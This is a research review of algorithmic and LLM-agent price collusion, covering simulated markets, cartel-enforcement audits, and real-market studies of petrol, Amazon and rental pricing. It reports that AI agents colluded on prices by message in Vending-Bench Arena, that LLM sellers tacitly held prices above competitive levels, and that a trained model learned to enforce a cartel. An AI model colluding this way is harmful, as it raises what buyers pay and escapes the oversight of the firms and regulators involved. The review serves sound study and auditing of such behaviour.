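In the two-seller market, where the gain is 0.074 and the loss 0.115, the threshold discount factor rises from the earlier 0.39 to 0.56 when the rival notices half of the price cuts, and to 0.87 when it notices one in ten. For agents with a discount factor of 0.95, a 4% chance of detection would be enough to deter a cut, so missing some cuts should hardly matter. In the run that Keppo and colleagues examine, however, the agent without price data stayed at 1.60 both when its rival tried to lead prices up to 1.65 and when the rival went down to 1.55.

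Keppo and colleagues attribute the Q-learning results to the two kinds of program being unable to read each other's signals. That may be right, but their Q-learners had trained against other Q-learners, and trained Q-learners also stop cooperating when researchers pair them with an unfamiliar Q-learner. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain much of the fall, even if the difference between the algorithms had no effect.

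The GPT-5-mini results fit the title's claim of fragility less well. The mixed pairs charged less than the patient pair, as with DeepSeek, but every one of these averages is above the monopoly price of 1.92. Two patient agents at 2.31 drive away so many buyers that each earns only about 0.24, barely more than at the Nash price. At 2.00, where the patient and the myopic agent ended up, each earns about 0.33, close to what a cartel would make. The difference in patience lowered the price and brought the sellers nearer to the cartel's profit. (A plain instruction not to collude had a far larger effect on GPT-5-mini, taking the patient pair's price almost to cost.)

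### Who leads, and who earns the money

Sellers who buy pricing tools from different vendors may end up with models from different developers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied the mix of four model families: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Each of the eleven mixes had 20 runs of 200 periods. The agents saw the last 20 periods and could keep only a short plan and a short insight. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

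| Four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

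The all-GPT market had the lowest profits and the highest prices. Its agents kept moving towards one another's prices without settling, and in 14 of the 20 runs the average price rose so far above the monopoly price that sales fell to almost nothing. Buyers were paying more than a cartel would have charged, although the low profits alone might suggest competition.

On average, the mixed markets were not significantly less profitable than the uniform ones. Results depended heavily on whether Gemini was among the sellers. In every run, all Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and all Claude agents at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them, so markets that started at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the Nash profit. The agents described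 this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

The sellers that kept prices up gained less than the rivals that undercut them. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini one of 0.59. The gap lasted because, after period 30, Gemini agents lowered their price only 22% of the time in the period after a rival undercut them. Fish and colleagues had found something similar when one seller used the profit prompt and the other the volume prompt. The seller with the volume prompt charged less and earned more.

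Economists call this pattern price leadership. The leader bears the cost of a high price, and the followers sell just below it. Leading can still be more profitable than having no leader, since Gemini's 0.59 is more than twice what DeepSeek sellers earned among themselves. But each seller would rather someone else used the leading model, and if they all chose DeepSeek, they would lose most of the profit.

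The ranking of the models may not last, because Lee used only each developer's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and only one prompt. None of the seven effects of mixing models remains significant on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The best-supported effect is the fall in the market with one of each model, which appears in both batches of runs and remains significant after correction on a second test.

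### When agents can also send messages

Agents in all of these experiments could communicate only through their prices. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, published results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench Arena, where competing agents can also send each other messages. According to Fish and colleagues, the models used these messages to collude. Arranging prices by message is much closer to what an ordinary cartel does, so the result is poor evidence on whether agents can collude through prices alone. It does suggest that experiments without messages may understate collusion where sellers' agents can contact one another.

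*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes the Arena's outcome as "de-facto price cartels". In the paper's own simulated market, most sellers went bankrupt.

### Undercutting to the point of bankruptcy

In that market, which Karten and colleagues call "The Crash", five sellers offer an identical good for 365 days. Each seller starts with 500 in cash and decides every day how much stock to buy, at 1 per unit, and what price to charge. It also pays 2 a day in overheads and a 5% tax on its cash. About 30 buyers arrive each day, look at three sellers picked at random and buy from the cheapest. A seller whose cash drops below zero leaves the market permanently.

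Each model had three runs, and all five sellers in a run used the same model. With Gemini 3 Flash, 13 of the 15 sellers (87%) went bankrupt, and with GPT 5.4, 10 did (67%). Sellers undercut one another until the price fell below the cost of the good, and the survivors then raised it to about three and a half times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no seller went bankrupt and the price settled at 1.94. Three runs per model is a very small sample, but the difference between 13 bankruptcies and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

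Letting buyers compare more sellers caused more sellers to fail. When buyers could see all five, more than 65% of the sellers failed with each of the three models, even though every agent had instructions to keep its price above cost.

Several features of this market could explain why prices collapsed here and stayed high elsewhere:

- **Identical goods.** In the market that Fish and colleagues used, some buyers stay with a seller who charges more. Here, a seller loses every buyer who can see a cheaper offer, so a cut of one cent can win a great many sales.
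- **Fixed costs and bankruptcy.** In the other simulations, sellers at the Nash price still make a profit, and they can wait out a price war of any length. Here, five sellers who share 30 sales a day sell six units each, so overheads add 0.33 to the cost of a unit. A price of 1.30 loses money even though it is above the cost of the good, and a seller who waits too long is out of the market.
- **Short memory.** The agents saw only the last three days of their own history, against 100 periods in the experiments of Fish and colleagues and 20 in Lee's. That may be too little to notice that a price cut last week brought everyone's price down.
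- **More sellers.** Five DeepSeek agents did not manage to agree on a price in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues either, but they stayed above the competitive level.

Identical goods cannot be the whole explanation. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents sell identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. Agents that saw the full recent history of both sellers' prices and set one price each period kept prices well above cost. Other agents saw only a summary of past results. Every 25 periods, they chose a set of prices and a probability for each, and the program drew prices from that set. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level.

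The format of an agent's history and answer can therefore determine whether prices stay high, which lends some support to the short-memory explanation. But the two designs differ in several ways, so differences other than memory could also explain the result.

The choice of model also matters, as the Claude sellers' survival shows, but a model does not price the same way in every market. Gemini was the price leader in Lee's experiments and had the most bankruptcies in The Crash. The versions differed (3.1 Flash-Lite and 3 Flash), as did almost everything else about the two markets. Nobody has yet varied the goods, fixed costs, memory and number of sellers one at a time in any of these markets, so the size of each effect is unknown.

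## Can prices stay high when nobody punishes a price cut?

Prices can stay high for more than one reason even when nobody punishes a price cut. Researchers who simulate a market know its demand formula, so they can easily tell when prices are above the competitive level, but it is much harder to tell what keeps them there. The cause determines whether some economists would call the result collusion and, more importantly, what would bring prices down.

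### Two meanings of "collusion"

Bichler and colleagues define *algorithmic collusion* broadly, to include high prices with or without punishment. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington's stricter definition, under which sellers collude only if rewards and punishments give each of them a reason to keep its price high. They attribute high prices without punishment to a failure to optimise, meaning that at least one seller could earn more by changing its price but hasn't discovered this. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, where they describe sellers who charge high prices, make no threats and could not do noticeably better.

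Suppose a regulator finds two sellers charging 1.80 in a market where the competitive price is 1.47. If each would answer a price cut with a price war, undercutting loses money, so even a seller with much better software would keep its price at 1.80, and the regulator would have to stop the retaliation. If the sellers have never learned that undercutting is profitable, there is no retaliation to stop, and the first seller to improve its program will start to compete. If prices are high because one seller reprices faster than the other, neither a ban on retaliation nor better software will help. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) treats this last case as a distinct harm that arises in competitive markets and needs its own policy.

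### A fast seller and a slow one

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, work out how a difference in speed raises prices. Their mechanism is easiest to follow with two sellers who have no costs and each sell

1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price

A seller's most profitable price is then 0.5 + 0.25 × its rival's price. If both choose at the same time, both charge the Nash price, 0.667.

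Now one seller reprices every few minutes and the other once a week. The fast seller always charges whatever earns it the most against the slow seller's current price, and the slow seller anticipates this. The slow seller's best price is 0.714, and the fast seller responds with 0.679.

| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
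| Equal speed (Nash) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| One fast, one slow | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Cartel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If the fast seller kept its price at 0.667, the slow seller's profit would fall to 0.442 when it raised its own price to 0.714. The increase is profitable only because the fast seller raises its price too, which sends some buyers back to the slow seller. The fast seller's response also makes a price cut less attractive, because it comes before the cut has won many sales.

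In Brown and MacKay's example, the effect is small because buyers pay little attention to the rival's price. A seller's sales rise one-for-one with the rival's price, and the Nash price is 1. With a very fast rival, the slow seller charges 1.50 and the fast one 1.25, and their profits rise from 1 each to 1.13 and 1.56. A cartel would charge 1.50 and earn each member 1.50, so the fast seller does better than it would in a cartel. The slow seller gains less, but it has no reason to buy faster software, because equal speed would take both prices back to 1.

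The fast seller gives up no profit when it follows a price cut, and it would do the same if it expected never to meet this rival again, so it isn't punishing anyone. But the difference between following a price cut and punishing one can be small. In the Brookings article *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, a fast retailer always undercuts its rival by $3, and prices rise from a competitive $15 to $20 at the rival and $17 at the fast retailer. The article describes the fast retailer as able to threaten its rival.

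Collusion is harder to distinguish from competition when both sellers use fast algorithms. In Brown and MacKay's example, suppose each seller's program charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price. A seller who charges *p* against this rule sells 1 − *p* + (1 + *p*/3), or 2 − 2*p*/3, and earns the most at a price of 1.50. Both sellers therefore end up at the cartel price, although neither program remembers past prices or starts a price war. The rule follows a price cut by only a third of its size, while a seller maximising current profit would follow by half. The price level shows that the rule isn't competitive, because the most profitable reply to 1.50 is 1.25, but an inspector reading the code could not know that without a good estimate of demand. The rule keeps prices high only if both programs react almost instantly, before a price cut has won significant sales.

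### What retailers' prices reveal about speed

Brown and MacKay also recorded hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers changed prices at all hours, one once a day, and two once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more price changes than usual to that product over the next three days, so they were evidently watching their slower rivals.

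The slower retailers also charged more for identical products. The retailer that updated prices daily charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more. The theory predicts this pattern, but slower retailers might charge more for other reasons, such as having customers who rarely shop around. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main cause.

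To estimate how much speed matters, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the five retailers and calculated what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. Average prices in the fitted model are 5.2% higher than in that hypothetical market, profits are 9.6% higher, and buyers are 4.1% worse off. The 5.2% depends on their assumption that costs were the same everywhere and on market shares they inferred from Google searches. Even in the simultaneous market, the weekly retailers would charge 32% and 36% more than the fastest one. The most striking part of the evidence, the 30% gap, therefore comes from differences in demand in this model, and speed has the much smaller effect of raising everyone's prices.

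### Sellers who misread their market

Prices can also be high because the programs have learned something false. In the earlier market, each seller sells 1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price, but now neither seller knows this formula. Each tries different prices, fits a straight line to its own prices and sales while ignoring the rival's price, and charges whatever price looks best on that line.

If the two sellers experiment independently, the rival's price changes only add noise, so the fitted line has the right slope and prices settle at 0.667. But if their prices happen to rise and fall together, each seller sees its sales fall by only half a unit for every unit it adds to its price, because the rival's simultaneous increase sends some buyers back to it. The fitted line is then sales = 1 − 0.5 × own price, and the best price on it is 1, which is what a cartel would charge. If the rival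 moves in the same direction by half as much on average, both settle at 0.80. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies the general problem of pricing from a wrong demand model, including in a market calibrated to American apartment rentals.

Two sellers' pricing programs can try the same prices at the same time without any plan to do so. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a study by Hansen and colleagues of two copies of the same deterministic program, which try the same prices in the same order. In the market modeled by Calvano and colleagues, each copy would earn a profit of 0.337 when both charge 1.925 and 0.223 when both charge 1.473. Neither would ever earn the 0.412 that comes from undercutting, because they always charge the same price. The same paper describes work by Banchio and Mantegazza on programs that experiment at random.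 The two sellers' choices can still become correlated if a program updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged.

Some evidence on bandit algorithms, which keep a running estimate for each price and don't track what rivals do, is consistent with prices staying high without punishment. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), prices stayed above the competitive level when all sellers used a bandit algorithm called UCB-T. Prices fell as more sellers joined, but remained above that level. They also fell when some sellers used a different bandit algorithm, as one would expect if the high prices depended on all sellers experimenting in the same way.

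A program can also abandon a good price too early. Suppose a seller first tries 1.662 when its rival is charging 1.473. It earns 0.195, so its program rates 1.662 below 1.925, which has earned 0.337. Once the rival also charges 1.925, a price of 1.662 would earn 0.412, but the program learns this only if it tries 1.662 again. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes have studied a program that also updates its estimates for the prices it did not charge, using the profit each would have brought. This requires some knowledge of demand, but perhaps not much. Brookings cites work in which a learning program stopped reaching collusive prices once it was given the information that lower prices bring a larger share of sales.

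That remedy may not work for LLM agents, because those studied by Fish and colleagues kept their prices high even though they had the information that a lower price sells more. It is also unclear how much of the original Q-learning result comes from such errors. Several papers, including *Artificial Collusion*, attribute the high prices to the way the programs learn, whereas Calvano and colleagues have evidence of punishment, since a price war follows when one program is forced to cut its price. Both explanations could be right for different programs. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe simulations in which programs with too little memory to make threats still reached high prices, but only when their exploration was limited.

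A seller whose pricing program has a learning error earns less than it could with a better program, so each seller has a reason to fix its own, even though the sellers as a group would be better off if nobody did.

### A rival that never reacts

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues construct a case in which neither seller is making a mistake. The case involves *regret*, the profit a seller would have made by charging the best single price in every period, minus the profit it actually made. Suppose prices can only be multiples of 0.10, the cheaper seller makes the only sale in each period, and the rival charges 0.50 once and then 0.80 three times. A seller who charges 0.40 throughout earns 1.60. The best single price was 0.70, which would have lost the first sale but won the other three, earning 2.10. The seller's regret is therefore 0.50, or 0.125 per period.

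A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per period shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. Many standard learning methods have this property. It looks harmless because the regret calculation takes the rival's past prices as given and ignores how the rival would have reacted to different prices from the seller, so nothing in it is designed to reward or punish. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when two sellers of identical goods both use common no-regret methods, prices fall to the competitive level.

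Prices do not fall if only one seller, the learner, uses a no-regret method and the other draws its price at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of the learner's price. Suppose that goods cost nothing to make, one buyer will pay up to 1, and the fixed seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the learner charges *p*, it is the cheaper seller with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 0.50, so a no-regret learner will end up charging about 0.50 nearly all the time and earning an average of 0.25 a period. The fixed seller makes the sale when it draws a price below 0.50, and earns an average of 0.125 a period. The buyer therefore pays an average of 0.375, although the Nash price in this market is close to zero.

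The fixed seller can do better with a more carefully chosen price distribution. It never charges less than 0.37, and the chance that its price exceeds any price *p* between 0.37 and 1 is 0.37 ÷ *p*. The learner then earns *p* × 0.37 ÷ *p*, or 0.37, at every such price. A tiny change to the distribution makes prices near 1 look best to the learner. Once the learner charges those prices, the fixed seller is cheaper nearly every time it draws a price below 1, and it also earns about 0.37. The buyer now pays about 0.74 on average, nearly three quarters of the monopoly price.

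The fixed seller cannot threaten anyone because it never reacts, and the learner reacts only to raise its own profit. For a somewhat stricter class of learners, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount per period by switching to any other algorithm. The fixed seller could win more sales by setting prices at the top of its range less often, but lower prices would then be more profitable for the learner, so it would lower its prices too.

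This is close to what happens between Brown and MacKay's two retailers. The fixed seller is like the slow retailer, in that the other seller adapts to its price. It randomises its price because a rival selling identical goods would undercut any single price. In both cases prices are high because one seller commits to a pricing policy and the other adjusts to it, so a rule that banned threats would not cover either case.

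It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. The 0.74 figure comes from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical calculations for markets with up to 200 possible prices. The result they prove for any no-regret learner is much weaker, guaranteeing a seller who prices at random only about 1% of the monopoly revenue. Their model also assumes that there are only two sellers, that total sales do not depend on price, and that sellers can see the whole distribution from which the rival draws its price. The result is best read as a counterexample to the claim that high prices require either threats or mistakes.

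### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Finding out whether anyone enforces a high price requires knowing how a rival would react to a price cut that hasn't happened. With Q-learners, Calvano and colleagues could force a cut and watch. LLM agents are harder to test because they can give different answers to the same request, so a price might change after the cut for no reason. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, get around this with an audit that compares two copies of the same market:

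1. Let the market run, then save its state, including every agent's price history and notes.
2. In one copy, force one agent to cut its price for a single period, usually by 10%.
3. Run both copies onward with the same random draws, so that they differ only because of the cut.
4. Divide the difference in the rival's price between the two copies by the size of the cut.

If both sellers charge 1.81 and the audit forces one down to 1.63, the rival's response is 1 if it charges 1.63 in the next period and 0 if it stays at 1.81. When no cut was forced, the copies made the same decision 94% to 98% of the time for models that Tran and Yu ran themselves. For models they accessed through OpenAI's service, which reproduces the shared random draws less reliably, the figure was 23% to 45%. The lower agreement makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

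Sellers normally respond somewhat to a rival's price cut even without collusion. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, which the audit also uses, a rival that cares only about current profit lowers its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than this and the cut loses money over the next few periods for the seller who made it. Their definition doesn't depend on why the rival responds, so a program that mechanically copies the other seller's last price can enforce a cartel, and so could the one-click rule in the experiment of Hillenbrand and colleagues.

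A second test multiplies every amount of money in the market by ten. Sellers that respond correctly to costs and demand should also multiply their prices by ten, whether they compete or collude. A seller that follows a fixed rule such as "cost plus 0.50" will not, so its apparent collusion will change or vanish.

Q-learners passed the audit as real enforcers. One period after a forced cut, the rival's price dropped by 1.3 times the size of the cut, and the seller that had made the cut lost money. This supports Calvano and colleagues' reading of their own experiment, although economists still argue about how much such responses prove. (In a simulated trading market, the same kind of program restrained itself without any punishment.)

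### Most prompted models do not punish

Tran and Yu then tested nine LLMs that had only a prompt and no training in the market. Only one, GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a seller that only maximised current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Yet only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level.

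The other models' high prices came largely from habit. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, changing the currency changed the results in six of the seven set-ups they tested, which suggests that those agents were anchoring on particular numbers. One model, Qwen3-32B, responded to price cuts by more than the baseline, but it also did so when told that only the current period's profit counted. An agent told this has no reason to punish a rival, so the response is unlikely to be strategic.

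The same control casts doubt on Fish and colleagues' earlier evidence of mild punishment, which they inferred from the way an agent's price follows its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found that pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, even when only the current period counted. The agents' notes are also an unreliable sign of punishment. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but open models that never retaliated still mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs. Such notes can still lead an agent to raise its price, as they did in Fish and colleagues' replays.

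### The same price, with and without an enforcer

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model with 600 million parameters, against three kinds of rival. Training made an answer more likely if it led to more profit than the answers in parallel sessions. Before training, the model priced far above the monopoly level and earned about an eighth of the Nash profit.

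One version of the model trained against a copy of itself. Another trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which always charges what the model charged in the previous period. A third trained against a cheater, which starts at the monopoly price and undercuts it by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods. The cheater stops undercutting only after a costly price war, and then only for ten periods. After training, Tran and Yu paired each version with a copy of itself and ran the audit. The table shows the results for each version's first training run, with the gain from a price cut given as a share of one period's Nash profit.

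| Trained against | Usual price (cost is 1) | Profit, relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| The cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The version that trained against itself learned to add 0.50 to its cost, which happens to put its price near the Nash price of 1.47. It still added 0.50 when Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, so it had learned a fixed markup and was not responding to its rival. A price cut loses money in this pair too, but only because any cut from near the Nash price does.

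The other two versions both charge 2.00 and earn the same profit, so their prices don't reveal which is which. The tit-for-tat version learned that undercutting was unprofitable, because its training rival always copied a cut. But that rival never cut first, so the version never learned to respond to a cut, and a newcomer could undercut it freely. The cheater-trained version learned to match a cut, because in training this was profitable in the next period. When it competes with a copy of itself, this matching makes undercutting unprofitable. If competing firms bought this model, they would get an enforced cartel that none of them had asked for and that was not a goal of the training.

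However, the enforcement is weak. Tran and Yu repeated the cheater training with nine random starting points, and a 10% cut lost money in only four of the resulting pairs, with a narrow loss in two of those. In two other pairs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even in pairs that enforced the high price, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.925 and both sellers gain when prices fall slightly.

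No language model discovered the price war that would have deterred the cheater, even though starting one would have earned the model more. A model can copy a rival's price from its prompt, but the prompt doesn't contain the war price. Each training run of the main model responded to a cheat roughly 40,000 times but tried the price war only 5 to 23 times, too few to learn from. When Tran and Yu forced the price war in one response in ten, all four runs learned it, though three then used it mostly in situations similar to those where it had been forced. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs with thirty times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 with the same amount. The language models may therefore have missed the price war because they explore so little, and longer or more varied training could help them find it.

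The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the market had two identical sellers and steady demand. With four enforcing pairs out of nine, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model in the pricing tests, with eight sessions of 100 periods, so the results are weak evidence of how current commercial models set prices. The audit also needs a market that someone can copy, which a regulator would rarely have. A forced one-period cut can miss a rival that punishes only large or repeated cuts.

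Even a perfect audit of this kind would not show that prices are competitive. In Brown and MacKay's model, the faster retailer follows a price cut only as far as doing so helps its current profit, so the audit would find no punishment. Buyers would still pay more than they would if both retailers repriced at the same speed.

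## What has been measured in real product markets?

Researchers cannot force a price cut in real markets as they can in simulations, so they rely on price records and often have to guess which sellers use pricing software. The most detailed studies cover German petrol stations, Amazon sellers and American landlords, and they have found both higher and lower prices after sellers adopt such software. The petrol software spread in 2017 and the rent data end in 2019, so neither study tests LLM agents.

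### Why a price rise after adoption proves little

If a landlord installs pricing software and its rents rise 5% over the next year, the software may have coordinated them with the rents of other landlords who use it, or it may have detected growing demand sooner than the landlord would have. Rents might also have risen without the software, because the neighbourhood became more popular or taxes and repairs became more expensive.

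Comparing sellers who use pricing software with those who don't fails to isolate the software's effect, because sellers choose whether to adopt it. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that American apartment buildings priced by software were built in 1995 on average, compared with 1980 for other buildings, and were nearly twice as likely to be in the top quality class. Newer, higher-quality buildings would charge more even without the software.

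Researchers usually measure how much a seller's price changed after it adopted a pricing algorithm, then subtract the change at similar sellers that did not adopt one. This works only if the two groups' prices would otherwise have moved in parallel. As a further safeguard, researchers can use an instrument, which is something that makes a seller more likely to adopt an algorithm but has no other influence on its prices.

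### German petrol stations

There was no list of the German stations that bought pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from each station's behaviour. They looked for structural breaks (abrupt, lasting changes) in several markers of algorithmic pricing. For example, a station would show a break if it had changed its price five times a day for months and then began changing it ten times a day. Most of the breaks came around the time the software went on sale, which makes it more likely that the software caused them.

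A station might buy pricing software because its margins were already changing, so Assad and colleagues used adoption by the station's headquarters as an instrument for the station's own adoption. When a brand adopts the software, its stations become more likely to use it regardless of local market conditions. The estimates would be biased if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its general pricing policy.

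According to the 2020 working paper, margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted.

The comparison with stations that had no local rival is the most informative part of the study, because those stations should also have gained if the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, or if headquarters had raised prices everywhere. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, conclude that the software may have softened competition. The two-station result also fits Werner's experiments, in which a single algorithm facing a single person did not raise prices. It fits less well with Brown and MacKay's account of the online retailers they studied, in which one fast seller is enough to raise both sellers' prices.

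The price records don't show how the programs kept margins high. The programs may have learned to respond to rivals' price cuts, or they may have stopped trying low prices. Both stations may also have bought their programs from the same vendor, but a break in a station's pricing pattern cannot show which vendor it used.

### Amazon sellers

Repricing tools initially lowered prices on Amazon. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff tracked sellers before and after they started using one. Their prices fell by about 17% and market prices by about 10%, as one would expect from rules that mostly undercut rivals.

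The companies that sell these tools have developed a way out of the price war, called resetting. Suppose two sellers undercut each other by 1% at a time and neither will go below $12. Starting from $20, they reach $12 after about 50 cuts. One seller's program then raises its price back to $20. The other's program is set to be 1% cheaper, so it raises its price to $19.80, and the undercutting starts again. The second seller has not agreed to anything and may not know that resetting exists.

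Musolff found that resetting works when there are fewer than six serious competitors. After one seller adopted it in such a market, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. That is enough to cancel the earlier fall: a $20 market price would drop to $18.07 when a seller first automated, then climb to $20.13 with resetting. (The sum is only illustrative, because the two estimates need not describe the same products.)

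In the model that fits Musolff's data best, sellers choose a rule that then sets their prices, and the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. He warns that prices could rise significantly if cycling spreads. But the cycles were still fairly rare, even though he looked only at products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, makes the much broader claim that the lower prices algorithms produce in real markets soon give way to higher ones. Resetting shows how that can happen, but it is rare in Musolff's data, so the claim does not yet describe most of the products he studied.

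Lower prices might even last in some markets. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) considers sellers whose programs also decide how much to bid for advertising. If the programs learn not to outbid one another, advertising costs less, and sellers can pass some of the saving on to buyers. The paper predicts that the effect on prices depends on how much shoppers search. In its data, algorithm use was less associated with high prices where the estimated cost of searching was higher. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* gives toothpaste as an example of a product for which advertising matters more. Its example of a product that people compare carefully is electronics, where prices can rise above the competitive level. The paper's evidence is a correlation with an index of algorithm use, so it is weaker than Musolff's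 before-and-after comparison.

### Rents: following demand or coordinating?

Rental software has drawn the most attention, partly because the US Justice Department sued its largest vendor, RealPage, in 2024. For most of the period that Calder-Wang and Kim studied, landlords chose mainly between RealPage's YieldStar and a rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO). Each recommends a rent for every apartment, and managers reportedly accept RealPage's recommendations 80% to 90% of the time.

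Calder-Wang and Kim worked out by hand which management companies used the pricing software, from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media. They matched this to yearly rents and occupancy in about 37,000 buildings across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the software priced about a third of the apartments.

They then asked what the data should look like if the software merely reacts faster to demand, or if its users instead set rents to maximise their joint profit.

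| | Faster reaction, in a slump | Faster reaction, in a boom | Coordination, at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents, compared with non-users' | lower | higher | the same or higher |
| Users' occupancy, compared with non-users' | higher | lower | lower |
| Users' rents as more buildings adopt | fall | rise | rise |
| Users' occupancy as more buildings adopt | falls | rises | falls |

The last two rows need some explanation. In a slump, landlords without the software keep their rents too high and lose tenants to landlords who use it. As more landlords adopt the software, each user has fewer of these tenants to gain, so users' rents and occupancy both fall. If landlords coordinate, they hold out for higher rents and accept more empty apartments, so rents and occupancy move in opposite directions.

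In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, users' rents were nearly 4% lower than those of comparable non-users. From 2015 to 2018, their rents were 2% to 2.7% higher and their occupancy was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence that the software follows demand, because coordination alone would not produce them. Lower rents should also have raised occupancy, but that gain is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. The higher rents in the recovery are consistent with both following demand and coordination.

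Calder-Wang and Kim next compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. When YieldStar's share of local apartments rose by 10 percentage points, buildings that used YieldStar charged about 0.4% more and their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. The rival program's local share made no clear difference. Faster reaction cannot explain why rents rose while occupancy fell, but rising local operating costs could.

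### Whose profit do the rents maximise?

To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated a model of how renters choose among apartments in ten cities. In this model, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in their data raise rents by 1% together, they lose only 1.3%, because tenants have fewer other places to move to.

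Their test works as follows:

1. Use the demand model to calculate the profit margin each building would charge if its owner cared only about its own profit.
2. Calculate the margin it would charge if it also counted the profits of every other building on the same software.
3. Subtract each margin from the actual rent. This gives two estimates of the building's costs, one for each theory.
4. Check which set of costs looks more believable. Something that affects only margins, such as the number of similar buildings nearby, should not predict unexplained changes in costs.

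In the data for 2009 to 2017, a model in which YieldStar's users maximized their joint profit fitted better than one in which each user maximized its own. The same was true of LRO's users. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. RealPage bought LRO at the end of 2017, and for the next two years the test could not distinguish full coordination among all RealPage's customers from competition. Calder-Wang and Kim think this is because RealPage ran the two products separately.

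Coordination added an estimated $25 a month to the rent of an apartment priced by the software in 2019, or 1.4% of an average rent of $1,798. A rough calculation shows why the amount is so small. Only 21% of the tenants who leave one of these buildings move to another building in the data, and each program priced roughly a sixth of the apartments there. So for every 100 tenants driven away by a rent increase, only three or four move to a building that uses the same software. A landlord who cares only about its own profit has a margin of about 31% of the rent, or $550. Recovering 3.5% of lost tenants is therefore worth about $19 for each one lost, which is roughly how much a coordinating landlord would want to add to the rent.

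A July 2026 article from PYMNTS, which draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, gives another reason. When rival buildings are nearly full, they cannot take in many of the tenants who leave a landlord's building, so the landlord has less to gain from coordinating with them. The article also notes that a landlord may leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better-paying tenant later. Lower occupancy alone is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

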